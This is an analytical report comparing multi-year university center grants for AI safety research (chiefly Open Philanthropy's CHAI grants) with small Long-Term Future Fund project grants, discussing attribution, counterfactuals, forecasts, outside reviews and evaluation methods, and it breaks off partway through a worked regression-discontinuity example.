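# Judging what AI safety grants to university centers achieved, compared with short project grants

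## Two kinds of grant and what it means to credit an outcome to one

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, and in particular how people can keep control of them as they become more capable. Charitable funders have supported it since the mid-2010s, and governments and AI companies now fund it too. Some of the money has gone to university research groups, several million dollars at a time, and some has gone to single researchers in amounts that cover a year's living costs or less. Funders would like to know which kind of grant does more per dollar, but this is hard to find out, mostly because results arrive late and some would have happened without a grant.

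A *center grant* funds people and general activity at a university research center over multiple years, without specifying a particular result. A *short project grant* funds a person or small team for a stated piece of work or training over roughly a few months to a year.

### A center and a fund

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *About* describes its mission as turning AI research toward "provably beneficial systems". Its leader is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and its executive director is Mark Nitzberg. CHAI's *Our People* includes faculty from Cornell, Michigan and Princeton as well as Berkeley.

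The launch money came through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The public write-up of that first grant, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, lists the amount as $5,555,550 over five years, awarded in August 2016. It lists topics the center "may focus on", such as how a machine could learn human values from text and video, but names no paper or system that Russell had to deliver. Open Philanthropy also thought that long-term support would make it easier for him to recruit.

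In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal more than twice as large, $11,955,246 over another five years, so that CHAI could expand its research and student training. The date comes from *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, so it may differ from the sum first agreed. The two grants total about $17.5 million, or $1.1 million a year in the first period and $2.4 million a year in the second.

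The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made much smaller grants. A few fund managers, most of them part-time, distributed pooled donations to people whose work they expected to improve humanity's long-run prospects. The fund's *November 2020* (2020), a report on one round of grants, lists ten awards in the regular round, from $3,579 to $100,000, with an average of about $35,500. A typical one went to Lee Sharkey, who received $44,668 to spend the year before his PhD on methods for monitoring what goes on inside an artificial agent while it runs. He proposed to review the literature and then try to advance the methods that looked promising.

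The LTFF is now closing. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Some of these had little to do with AI, such as grants for pandemic modelling and forecasting research. Open Philanthropy's two main grants to CHAI add up to half as much as the LTFF gave in total. *Closing the LTFF*, the managers' announcement, explains that the name is being retired because the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, and a new team has yet to earn that reputation. Its replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, makes grants of similar size, typically offering individuals and new projects $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000.

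### Grants that fit neither description well

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the largest recent program that could count as either kind of grant. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026 in its release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and funded 60 projects with £27 million. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, at least ten times the LTFF's average.

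Many recipients of Alignment Project grants are the sort of people who lead university centers. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three Stanford professors on two projects, one of which is a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system. But the grants have the terms of project grants. Applicants set out defined objectives and expected outcomes, and according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, they normally receive the money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months in general, but 4 to 6 months when AISI is the funder.

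So the Alignment Project belongs with the project grants, at the large and long end. One question from its applicants shows what the difference means in practice: a project had to start within two weeks of the decision, which left no time to recruit researchers, and any delay in hiring would eat into the grant. Money on those terms favors people who are already in place. A five-year grant can pay for a doctoral student who has not yet applied. (AISI first promised another round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar program that year "unlikely".)

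A small grant can also resemble a center grant. In November 2020, alongside its regular awards, the LTFF gave up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, for tuition and living costs during a three-year PhD at Cambridge. His subject was the analogy between the development of human intelligence and that of artificial general intelligence. The grant was small by CHAI's standards and came from a fund known for short projects, but it paid for several years of academic training, which is largely what a center grant pays for.

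The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $250,000 for another PhD and $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, to spend on students and computing as he saw fit. The Krueger award resembles a small center grant. The same round includes $48,000 for CHAI to hire research engineers. Sorting grants by funder would misclassify all three, or at least leave their classification in doubt. Sorting by what the money was for, and for how long, works better, but it still leaves unclear cases like Ngo's, which an evaluator should report separately.

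### Terms for talking about results

Funders and grantees use words like "impact" loosely, so this report uses five narrower terms and a fraction derived from one of them.

- An *output* is what the grantee produces, such as a paper or a graduate. Sharkey's literature review would be an output.
- An *outcome* is the later change that the output causes. If an AI company began to monitor its systems with a method Sharkey developed, that would be an outcome.
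- The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the funder had not made the grant. For Ngo, one candidate is that he would have waited a year and then started the same PhD on university money. The *counterfactual share* is the fraction of an observed result that would not have occurred without the grant: if a center trains ten safety researchers and six of them would have gone into safety work regardless, the share is 40%.
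- *Attribution* means crediting a result to a particular grant, as opposed to other funders, the university or the person's own plans. Adam Gleave was a PhD student at CHAI from 2017 to 2023 and founded FAR AI, a safety research organization; anyone who lists FAR AI among the results of Open Philanthropy's money is making an attribution.
- A *selection effect* is a difference between funded and unfunded people that existed before the money arrived. Students who can win a place at Berkeley would probably publish more than the average doctoral student wherever they went.

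Outputs are much easier to count than outcomes, and official forms tend to mix the two. The Alignment Project's final report must cover findings, deliverables and "overall impact", and UK AISI then checks whether the project met its "agreed outcomes". In most cases UK AISI can only check outputs, because a project that has just ended has had little time to change anyone's practice.

### What happened, what would have happened anyway, and whose money it was

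Anyone judging a grant has to deal with these three matters, and a funder can get each one wrong independently of the others.

The records of what happened are incomplete. CHAI's staff list still describes the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, so a headcount taken from it needs checking against other records. The LTFF made some of its grants anonymously, so outsiders cannot look up what those recipients went on to do. Gleave, who was also one of the fund's managers, conceded that anonymity makes accountability to donors harder.

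Even with full records, the answer depends on which outcomes the evaluator chose to count. Ngo completed only part of his PhD. Transformer's news report *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* states that he was at the company from 2021 as a governance researcher and worked extensively on safety. The grant produced nothing if the evaluator counts Cambridge doctorates, but it produced one result if the evaluator counts people who went on to work on AI safety, at least until Ngo resigned.

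How much credit the grant deserves for Ngo's career depends on what he would have done without it, and the LTFF's own write-up supports two readings. Asya Bergal, the manager who wrote it, explained that Ngo had missed the deadline for university funding and would otherwise have had to wait another year. If so, the grant saved him a year. She also wrote that continued work at DeepMind would have been mostly engineering, and that she was excited to have him work on philosophy full-time instead. If he would otherwise have stayed at DeepMind, the grant may have changed the direction of his career. The value of the $150,000 grant differs greatly between the two readings, and nothing in Ngo's later record settles which is right. Gleave expected that most of the fund's PhD grants had "merely accelerated" people's entry into a program.

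For CHAI, the equivalent question is whether Berkeley would have had a center at all. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce one without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide that soon. This is fairly good evidence that no center would have opened in 2016 without the grant, but weaker evidence that the research would not have happened. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy considered that competition very tough and chose not to wait for the result. Without its grant, some of the same work would have gone on under Russell's name, and a center might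 still have opened a year or two later.

Funders sometimes try to establish whether research depends on a grant before they award it. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a separate program, the Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is the right thing to ask about, but applicants want the money and may not know what they would do without it.

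Selection effects make the problem worse, and they may well bias the results in opposite directions for the two kinds of grant. A center at a leading university attracts students who were likely to do well anyway, which makes the center look more effective than it is. Gleave worried about the reverse when individuals apply for PhD money. Strong candidates can usually get funding elsewhere, so a small fund gets a disproportionate number of applicants whom other funders have turned down. A direct comparison of CHAI graduates with LTFF grantees would therefore partly measure how the two groups differed before they were funded.

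Funders often end up paying less than the amount they announce. Ngo agreed to return part of his grant if other applications came through, so the LTFF reported it as "up to" $150,000. For the Krueger lab, the LTFF arranged with another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that the first $120,000 of anything that fund gave Krueger would go back to the LTFF, so the $200,000 award could cost the LTFF as little as $80,000. At CHAI, Russell's assistant works inside the center but is paid by a separate organization, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The LTFF also paid for engineers at CHAI in 2021, so a CHAI paper from that period could owe something to both a center grant and a short project grant. If both funders claim the whole paper, it is counted twice.

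### The choice a funder faces

In 2021 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to renew. The $11,955,246 renewal would have paid for about 280 small grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's average, but making that many would have been difficult. The fund spent only $1.4 million in all of 2020, so the renewal money would have lasted it more than eight years at that pace. Somebody would also have had to read the applications, and good ones were scarce. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, wrote in November 2020 that he had found it very hard to find researchers on technical AI risk he was excited about.

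A funder can't judge small grants from a handful of cases. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional large success that makes up for the rest. A random sample of ten grants might include no such success, and choosing the ten that people remember would overstate how common successes are. A fair comparison is between a center and a whole portfolio of small grants, including the failures.

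The renewal also raised a different question from the launch, because by 2021 CHAI had students and a name, and would probably have carried on in some form without the new grant. Open Philanthropy was paying for a larger CHAI for five more years. Even if the 2016 grant fully deserved credit for a good record in the first five years, that record would not show how much the next $12 million would add.

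## What funders expected and what evaluators have reported

When Open Philanthropy considered renewing CHAI's grant, it could have compared the center's record with what it had expected in 2016. This comparison only works if the funder wrote down its expectations before making the grant. Any center will have produced something after four or five years, and an evaluator who chooses the success criterion afterwards will tend to choose one that the center meets.

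### What Open Philanthropy expected of CHAI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave three reasons why a center at Berkeley would help to build AI safety as a field:

- Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it easier to learn about, and more of them would end up working on it than otherwise.
- Researchers already focused on safety could give it more of their time and do better work.
- A well-funded center at a major university would secure the topic's place within machine learning and AI research.

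These outcomes are all hard to check. A count of CHAI's students would not show how many of them would have worked on safety anyway. To find out whether researchers spent more time on safety, an evaluator would need to know how Russell and his seven listed colleagues divided their time before August 2016, and the grant page does not include that information. Academic standing is even vaguer, but a rise in safety papers at the main machine learning conferences would be some evidence of it.

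Open Philanthropy also considered how philanthropists had built new academic fields. It was still studying this history, but its impression so far was that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centers. Failed efforts may have included centers just as often. If so, the pattern is no reason to think that centers help.

### The forecast

Open Philanthropy published one numerical forecast with the grant. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have "a reasonably good reputation in the field" in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

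The spending condition measures CHAI's size. Open Philanthropy's grant was $1.1 million a year, so CHAI could reach $2 million only by finding other donors or using up the grant early. Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Reaching $2 million would therefore have shown that he could raise money and hire people, but not that those people were new to AI safety or did better work than before.

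The reputation condition comes closer to the aim of academic standing, but CHAI could have a good reputation while most machine learning researchers still ignored AI safety. The condition also required only one adviser's favorable opinion, and an adviser whom Open Philanthropy consulted about AI safety probably took the subject seriously already.

A forecast closer to the aims might have given the probability that, by August 2021, at least ten people who had never worked on AI safety before joining CHAI would be doing so full time. Someone could check that from CVs, though it still wouldn't show what would have happened without the grant.

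A single forecast of 50% also can't be judged accurate or inaccurate from its outcome. Open Philanthropy measures its forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. At *p* = 0.5, the score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A large set of 50% forecasts can still be informative, since about half of them should come true.

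The forecast came due in August 2018, and Good Ventures dates the renewal to January 2021. Open Philanthropy's page on the renewal names the investigator, Nick Beckstead, and explains what the money was for. It does not report whether the forecast came true or how the first grant had gone, and it contains no forecast for the next five years. Open Philanthropy presumably formed a view of CHAI's record before renewing, but the page gives outsiders no way to examine it. Open Philanthropy may also have made other forecasts, since it said in 2016 that it kept some private. UC Berkeley staff reviewed both grant pages before publication, and a funder is unlikely to be blunt on a page its grantee will review.

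### How Open Philanthropy's forecasts turned out in general

Open Philanthropy did publish a review of forecasts from all its grantmaking. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 382 of these true, 361 false and 115 "not assessed", and had not yet scored the other 487, so 45% of the forecasts that were due had no usable result. Prieto quotes a few forecasts but does not report how CHAI's turned out. Staff usually score forecasts while they investigate a renewal, so if Beckstead did this for CHAI, Open Philanthropy has had the results since about the end of 2020.

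The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 staff would have scored by answering 50% every time. Their probabilities were about right on average. For example, events they thought 30% likely happened roughly 30% of the time. The clear exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of these. Staff were much worse at telling which events would happen and which would not, scoring 0.037 on a measure of that ability that runs from 0 to 0.25. Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, which may explain the low score.

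Even these figures may overstate how accurate the forecasters were. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, as Prieto acknowledges, and wording like "reasonably good reputation" leaves room for generous scoring. Staff also chose what to predict, and only 2% of their forecasts were about something going wrong. A reader of the review worried that staff would pick things that were easy to foresee or did not matter much. Open Philanthropy replied that it was trying forecasts suggested by other people, but that this would be hard to expand because outsiders lack context and most of the information about a grant is confidential.

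Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, argued that the organization might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but could at least check whether predicted events happened. That is a sensible reason to make forecasts, but accurate forecasts don't show that a grant had an impact. A funder could predict its grantees' hiring and spending perfectly and still have no effect on how many people work on AI safety.

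### What the Long-Term Future Fund wrote down

The LTFF's managers scored each application from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact. In the fund's earlier years, they did not make forecasts. Habryka explained that writing a useful set of forecasts for his own organization, the discussion site LessWrong, took him at least five to ten hours, and that five opinionated managers would struggle to agree on what to measure. This is a reasonable objection for a $35,000 grant, but nobody can check a score of +3 two years later.

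The managers did some follow-up. They required progress reports from grantees and did a detailed review of earlier work when someone applied for more money. One manager expected to do most follow-up through these reviews, because a funding decision would depend on them. But grantees who gave up and never applied again would get the least attention, and their grants are the most likely to have failed.

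### An outsider's review of the small grants

The most useful public check on the LTFF's early grants came from Nuño Sempere, a researcher outside the fund who works on ways of estimating the value of projects. In 2021 he reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had by then had about two years to produce something. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* describes his deliberately quick method. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums that many of them used, but mostly did not contact them because that would have taken far more time. He then judged each grant against the purpose in the fund's public write-up, or against something of similar value if the grantee had changed plans.

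| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 (22%) |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 (18%) |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 (10%) |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 (14%) |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The success rate depends heavily on the six grants he could find little about. If all six count as failures, 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 48%. Excluding the six gives 11 of 17, or 65%, which assumes that they did about as well as the others. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 17 of 23, or 74%.

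The true figure is probably between 48% and 65%. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants with little public information, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so counting all the unknowns as failures is too harsh. On the other hand, people tend to publicize work that goes well, so the unknowns probably did worse than the rest. The unknown grants were also larger, at about $48,000 on average against $30,000 for the others. As a result, only 41% of the money went to grants that he rated as meeting or beating expectations. (Sempere himself wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than his own table gives by number of grants.)

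He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Counting them as unknowns would widen the possible range to 39–79% of 28 grants.

Sempere's ratings also contained mistakes. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) counted two significant errors and about six minor ones in his LTFF review, "out of 24 grants", although its table has 23. If both significant errors misclassified a grant, the true number of successes could be anywhere from 9 to 13 instead of 11, or 39% to 57% of the 23. Missing information creates more uncertainty than these errors do. He did worse in a similar review, making significant errors on at least three of ten forum posts.

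The ratings also measure results against expectations, so a fund that expects little will look good. Of the 17 grants with usable information, six did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. One reader thought this suggested that the managers' expectations were about right. Another pointed out that the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the total value. For a fund that relies on occasional large successes, the size of those successes matters more than the success rate, and the five categories cannot capture it.

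Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected". Views are an output, however, and he added that what probably matters is whether the videos produce researchers or donors or change society more broadly, which he could not tell.

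The other grant, of $50,000, supported a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer said the money kept the center open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", but noted that it was hard for a non-Russian to assess. The grant was not really for AI safety research, so even a precise success rate for the 23 grants would not show how often short AI safety projects succeed.

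### A funder that graded its own grant

Open Philanthropy had tried something similar with one of its own grants four years earlier. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a competition for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the prize money. The competition funded 37 projects, many of them three years long with average budgets of around $60,000 a year, so these project grants were often not short.

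Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is unusually careful about what it credits to the grant. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy did not claim these as its own results, noting that the competition would have gone ahead anyway and that its money probably had little marginal effect on them. Instead, it identified about eight projects that had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Based on their first-year reports, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

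Even the number eight is uncertain. Without Open Philanthropy's money, FLI might have funded some of those projects anyway by cutting other grants, in which case the extra money partly bought bigger budgets. Open Philanthropy also claimed most of the credit for four projects that had reached the second round because Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, argued for them on the review panel. It does not state whether these four overlap with the eight, so the total could be from eight to twelve. Those four also owe more to Amodei's time on the panel than to the $1,186,000.

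The authors were assessing a process they had taken part in. Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for it. They were still fairly candid. Lempel thought the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified his own time. They also reported becoming more worried about proposals that mention AI safety but continue research the applicants would have done anyway. An evaluator who counted only papers would miss this problem, because that research would still produce papers.

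FLI had to fund multi-year projects as a series of one-year grants, and some grantees reported that this made it harder to plan, hire and get approval from their universities. Open Philanthropy called this a minor lesson that did not affect its overall assessment.

Neither of Open Philanthropy's pages on CHAI contains a similar assessment, although the 2016 CHAI grant was nearly five times as large as the FLI grant.

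### Ranking different grants on one scale

None of these reviews directly compares a university grant with a small grant, but *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) does. Sempere asked six researchers whose judgment he trusted to estimate the counterfactual value of nine grants relative to one another. The grants ranged from $100,000 for machine learning security research at Stanford to $1,145,000 for AI safety research at UC Berkeley.

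Sempere first asked participants to compare grants in pairs. Then they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. For each grant and method, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, so changing the method changed the estimate by more than the person's stated uncertainty.

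After an hour's discussion, the participants mostly agreed, in the sense that their ranges overlapped. That standard is easy to meet when ranges are wide. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, one participant's range for a single grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another's range for the same grant ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the grant having done harm. Sempere regarded the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy, since group pressure could also have produced it.

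Many participants assigned most of the total value to one grant. Before the discussion, one participant assigned 71% of the value to a $429,770 grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, more than three times the share given to the next best grant. If value is that concentrated, a comparison between university grants and small ones depends mostly on how an evaluator judges one or two grants.

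For important decisions, Sempere recommended spelling out how a grant is supposed to help, step by step. He sketched this for the same Oxford group, GovAI. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that the British builder would be DeepMind. He assumed that GovAI's work raised the chance of a good result by five percentage points, from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by that increase gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, or a 0.16% reduction in existential risk. Sempere reported 0.081%, so he seems to have halved the figure by mistake. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and revised some of them, he got 0.52%.

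The five-point improvement came mostly from the fact that GovAI's Allan Dafoe had taken a senior strategy post at DeepMind. Sempere called the method very crude and thought a better figure might be anywhere from under half a point to more than five points. Still, the method lets a reader find the doubtful number and dispute it, which isn't possible with a bare statement that one grant is worth three times another.

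### Who should judge, and who should see the result

Sempere wrote an assessment of each LTFF grant he reviewed but published only the totals and the two examples. He worried that a public verdict would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that his mistakes would disproportionately harm the people they concerned. He recognized that withholding the assessments left donors and other outsiders knowing less about how the fund made decisions. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. At least one 2019 grantee told him he was welcome to publish the assessment of their grant.

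By 2024 some donors wanted more than totals. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked up a $100,000 grant that the LTFF made in July 2022 for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, Nicolae found no public sign of the game. Nicolae also reported many other grants with little to show and called for a thorough evaluation of everything the fund had paid for.

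The manager who handled the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. In the discussion under *Review of Past Grants*, he argued that most early-stage projects end this way, and he pleaded with donors not to expect analysis like that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed estimates of what health charities achieve per dollar. He wrote that nobody can do that for work on the long-term future, and that anyone who claims otherwise is lying. He has a point about precision, but Nicolae's complaint was that the game did not seem to exist, which can be checked without GiveWell's methods.

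Another manager said that grantees send progress reports every six months, so the fund had much of the information that Sempere lacked. An LTFF manager also agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of past grants, and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. In that statement, the manager did not explain what was wrong with them. The evaluations may have been poorly done, or the evaluators may have faced the same missing information and conflicting estimates as Sempere.

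The dispute is partly about the cost of evaluation. Participants in the discussion suggested spending around 2% of the fund's budget on it, or perhaps up to 8%, though one doubted that donors would like this. Sempere's 2022 experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At that rate, evaluating all of the LTFF's roughly 820 grants would take about 2,100 to 4,000 hours, or one to two years of full-time work. Even at $100 an hour, that would cost roughly 1% of the $35 million the fund gave away. But the experiment produced only rough rankings that often changed with the method, so a useful evaluation would probably cost more.

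Outside organizations have also assessed the fund as a whole to help donors choose where to give. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund and allocated it half the budget of a new fund of its own. The first finding listed is that the LTFF had high-quality applicants. This is a good reason to expect the next donation to do some good, but it is not evidence about what earlier grants achieved.

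Another possibility is that thorough evaluations of the large grants exist but outsiders can't read them. In 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship for aspiring AI safety researchers, responded to an audit which found that none of 17 training programs had published a comparison group. He said Coefficient Giving had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and published none of them, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd was in a good position to know about MATS, but he was guessing about the other grantees, which would include CHAI.

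Kidd also argued that an independent review would not necessarily be better than the funder's own. Judging AI safety work takes detailed technical knowledge, and Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who have it. Researchers disagree about whether some widely used training methods have made AI safer or more dangerous, so an expert in evaluation who lacks that knowledge might count harm as success.

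His critics answered that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a past grant caused. They also pointed out that few people in AI safety have any training in evaluation. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better but doubted that anyone could easily hire one.

Both sides make a reasonable case about who should do the work, but Kidd's argument is much weaker as a reason to keep the results private. Coefficient Giving could use its own experts and still publish their findings, so that readers could check the assumptions. One participant suggested starting with the funder's rough internal estimates for grants above $10 million, which would cover CHAI's 2021 renewal. Publishing does not seem very burdensome, at least for grantees. ML4Good, which trains people in AI safety, responded to the audit by releasing an impact assessment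 that it had previously used only in a funding application.

Sempere's worry about hurting individuals is harder to address when evaluating a center than a portfolio of small grants. With small grants, an evaluator can publish totals and leave out the names, as he did in 2021 and as Open Philanthropy mostly did in 2017. But any review of CHAI would also judge Stuart Russell and his colleagues, and aggregating the results wouldn't hide that. A funder may therefore be more reluctant to publish a review of a center, even though far more money is at stake. Reporting on the 2016 forecast would be easier, since UC Berkeley staff reviewed the page that announced it and Coefficient Giving could say in one sentence whether it came true.

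## Estimating what would have happened without the grant

Even if Coefficient Giving published the result of its 2016 forecast, readers would learn only how CHAI was doing two years after the grant, not how CHAI, or Stuart Russell without a center, would have done with no grant.

The effect of a grant on some result is

effect = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

where *Y*(1) is the result with the grant and *Y*(0) is the result without it. If a grantee publishes four papers in the two years after a grant and would have published three anyway, the effect is one paper and the counterfactual share is one in four. Nobody ever observes *Y*(0) for a grantee who got the money. An evaluator has to estimate it from something else, such as the record of a similar person whom the funder turned down.

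### Four different counterfactuals

"What would have happened anyway?" can mean at least four things, and evaluators often answer one of them as if it settled the rest:

- Would another funder have paid? If so, the grant mainly freed that funder's money for something else.
- Would the person have gone into AI safety anyway?
- Would someone equally good have filled the job? A graduate who wins a post at a safety organization may have beaten a candidate who would have done it just as well.
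- Would somebody else have had the idea soon afterwards?

An invented example shows how much the first three can matter together. Suppose a training program has ten graduates in safety jobs. There is a 60% chance that no other funder would have paid for the program. Without it, a typical graduate had a 40% chance of never entering the field. If a graduate had stayed out, there is a 50% chance that the employer would have found nobody as good. The funder can claim 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 extra well-filled jobs. An evaluator who asked graduates only about their own plans would have reported 10 × 0.4 = 4 extra jobs.

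People in the field disagree about how replaceable new researchers are. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote in 2025 that key institutions compete "ruthlessly" for a small pool of qualified people. But a commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* supposed that a job might attract 300 to 500 applicants, so employers would turn away many who were about as capable as the person they hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, suggests that both could be partly right, because young technical researchers are in good supply but senior people who could mentor them are scarce.

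If that is correct, the answer may differ between the two kinds of grant. A CHAI graduate with five years of research experience is probably harder to replace than someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship. This is a guess, because hardly anyone has asked employers. The closest evidence is from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, which counted 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. That count doesn't show that the employer's next choice would have been worse. A better method would be to ask hiring managers, at the time of hiring, who else was shortlisted and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

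Grants often make ideas and careers develop sooner than they otherwise would have. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the safety research group Timaeus, said that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence without the MATS fellowship, but that together they had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS says its main aim is to speed people into safety careers.

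If a grant leads someone to start a 20-year career one year early, it adds one year of work, a twentieth of what it would add by recruiting someone who would never have started. But Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. If only five years of useful work remain, one year is a fifth of the total. How much an early start is worth compared with a new recruit therefore depends partly on when the evaluator expects artificial general intelligence to arrive.

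### Asking grantees, following trends and matching

The easiest way to estimate *Y*(0) is to ask the grantee, which requires only a contact list and a decent response rate. The answers are sometimes informative. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, said it would not exist without MATS, and he is better placed to know than any outsider. But grantees may overstate the grant's effect because they feel grateful or hope for another, and people with good news are more likely to reply. MATS warns readers of its alumni survey that such answers are subjective and not a controlled estimate.

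Funders can get better answers by asking earlier and asking more concrete questions. "Which other offers do you hold, and when do they expire?" is easier to answer truthfully than "Would you have done this without us?" Asking before the funding decision also prevents the grant's outcome from influencing the answer, though applicants still have a reason to exaggerate their need.

A before-and-after comparison estimates *Y*(0) from the grantee's own past. It needs several measurements from before the grant, so the evaluator can tell a new change from a trend already under way. It works poorly in AI safety because interest in the field has grown so much since 2016. Almost any group that worked on safety in 2015 and still existed in 2021 would show a rise. For example, some of the rise in Robert Miles's average views after his LTFF grant might have come from a bigger audience for AI content in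 general.

Comparing grantees from different years can also mislead, because earlier grantees have had longer to publish. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of 33 fellows in one earlier cohort had at least one publication after the program, compared with 12 of 87 in a recent cohort that had had only about six months to publish.

In a matched comparison, the evaluator pairs each grantee with an unfunded person who looked similar beforehand, for example in degree, university and number of papers. General growth in the field affects both people, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The method needs data on everything that influenced both the funding decision and the later result, and data on motivation is likely to be missing. Two computer science graduates with identical CVs may differ greatly in how much they care about AI safety, and the one who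 cares more will be more likely both to apply for a safety grant and to work on safety without one. An evaluator who matched them on their CVs would mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the grant.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

A near-miss comparison compares applicants who narrowly received funding with those who narrowly missed it. It accounts for motivation much better because everyone in it applied. *Regression discontinuity* refines this by also correcting for the remaining difference in the two groups' scores. It requires a score for each applicant, a cutoff that decides who gets the money, and enough applicants near that cutoff.

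Here is an invented program that accepts everyone who scores 70 or more:

| Score | Decision | Applicants | Working in AI safety 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| 70–74 | Accepted | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 75–79 | Accepted | 40 | 22 (55%) |

1. Comparing everyone gives 42 of 80 accepted applicants in safety work (52.5%) against 22 of 80 rejected ones (27.5%), a difference of 25 percentage points. Some of this is a selection effect, because the accepted applicants were stronger to begin with.
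2. The near-miss comparison uses only the two middle rows and gives 50% − 30% = 20 points.
3. Those two rows still differ in score by about five points. On each side of the cutoff, five extra points of score go with five more percentage points in safety work. Regression discontinuity extends the trend on each side to the cutoff itself, at about 69.5. From below, this gives 32.5%, and from above, 47.5%.
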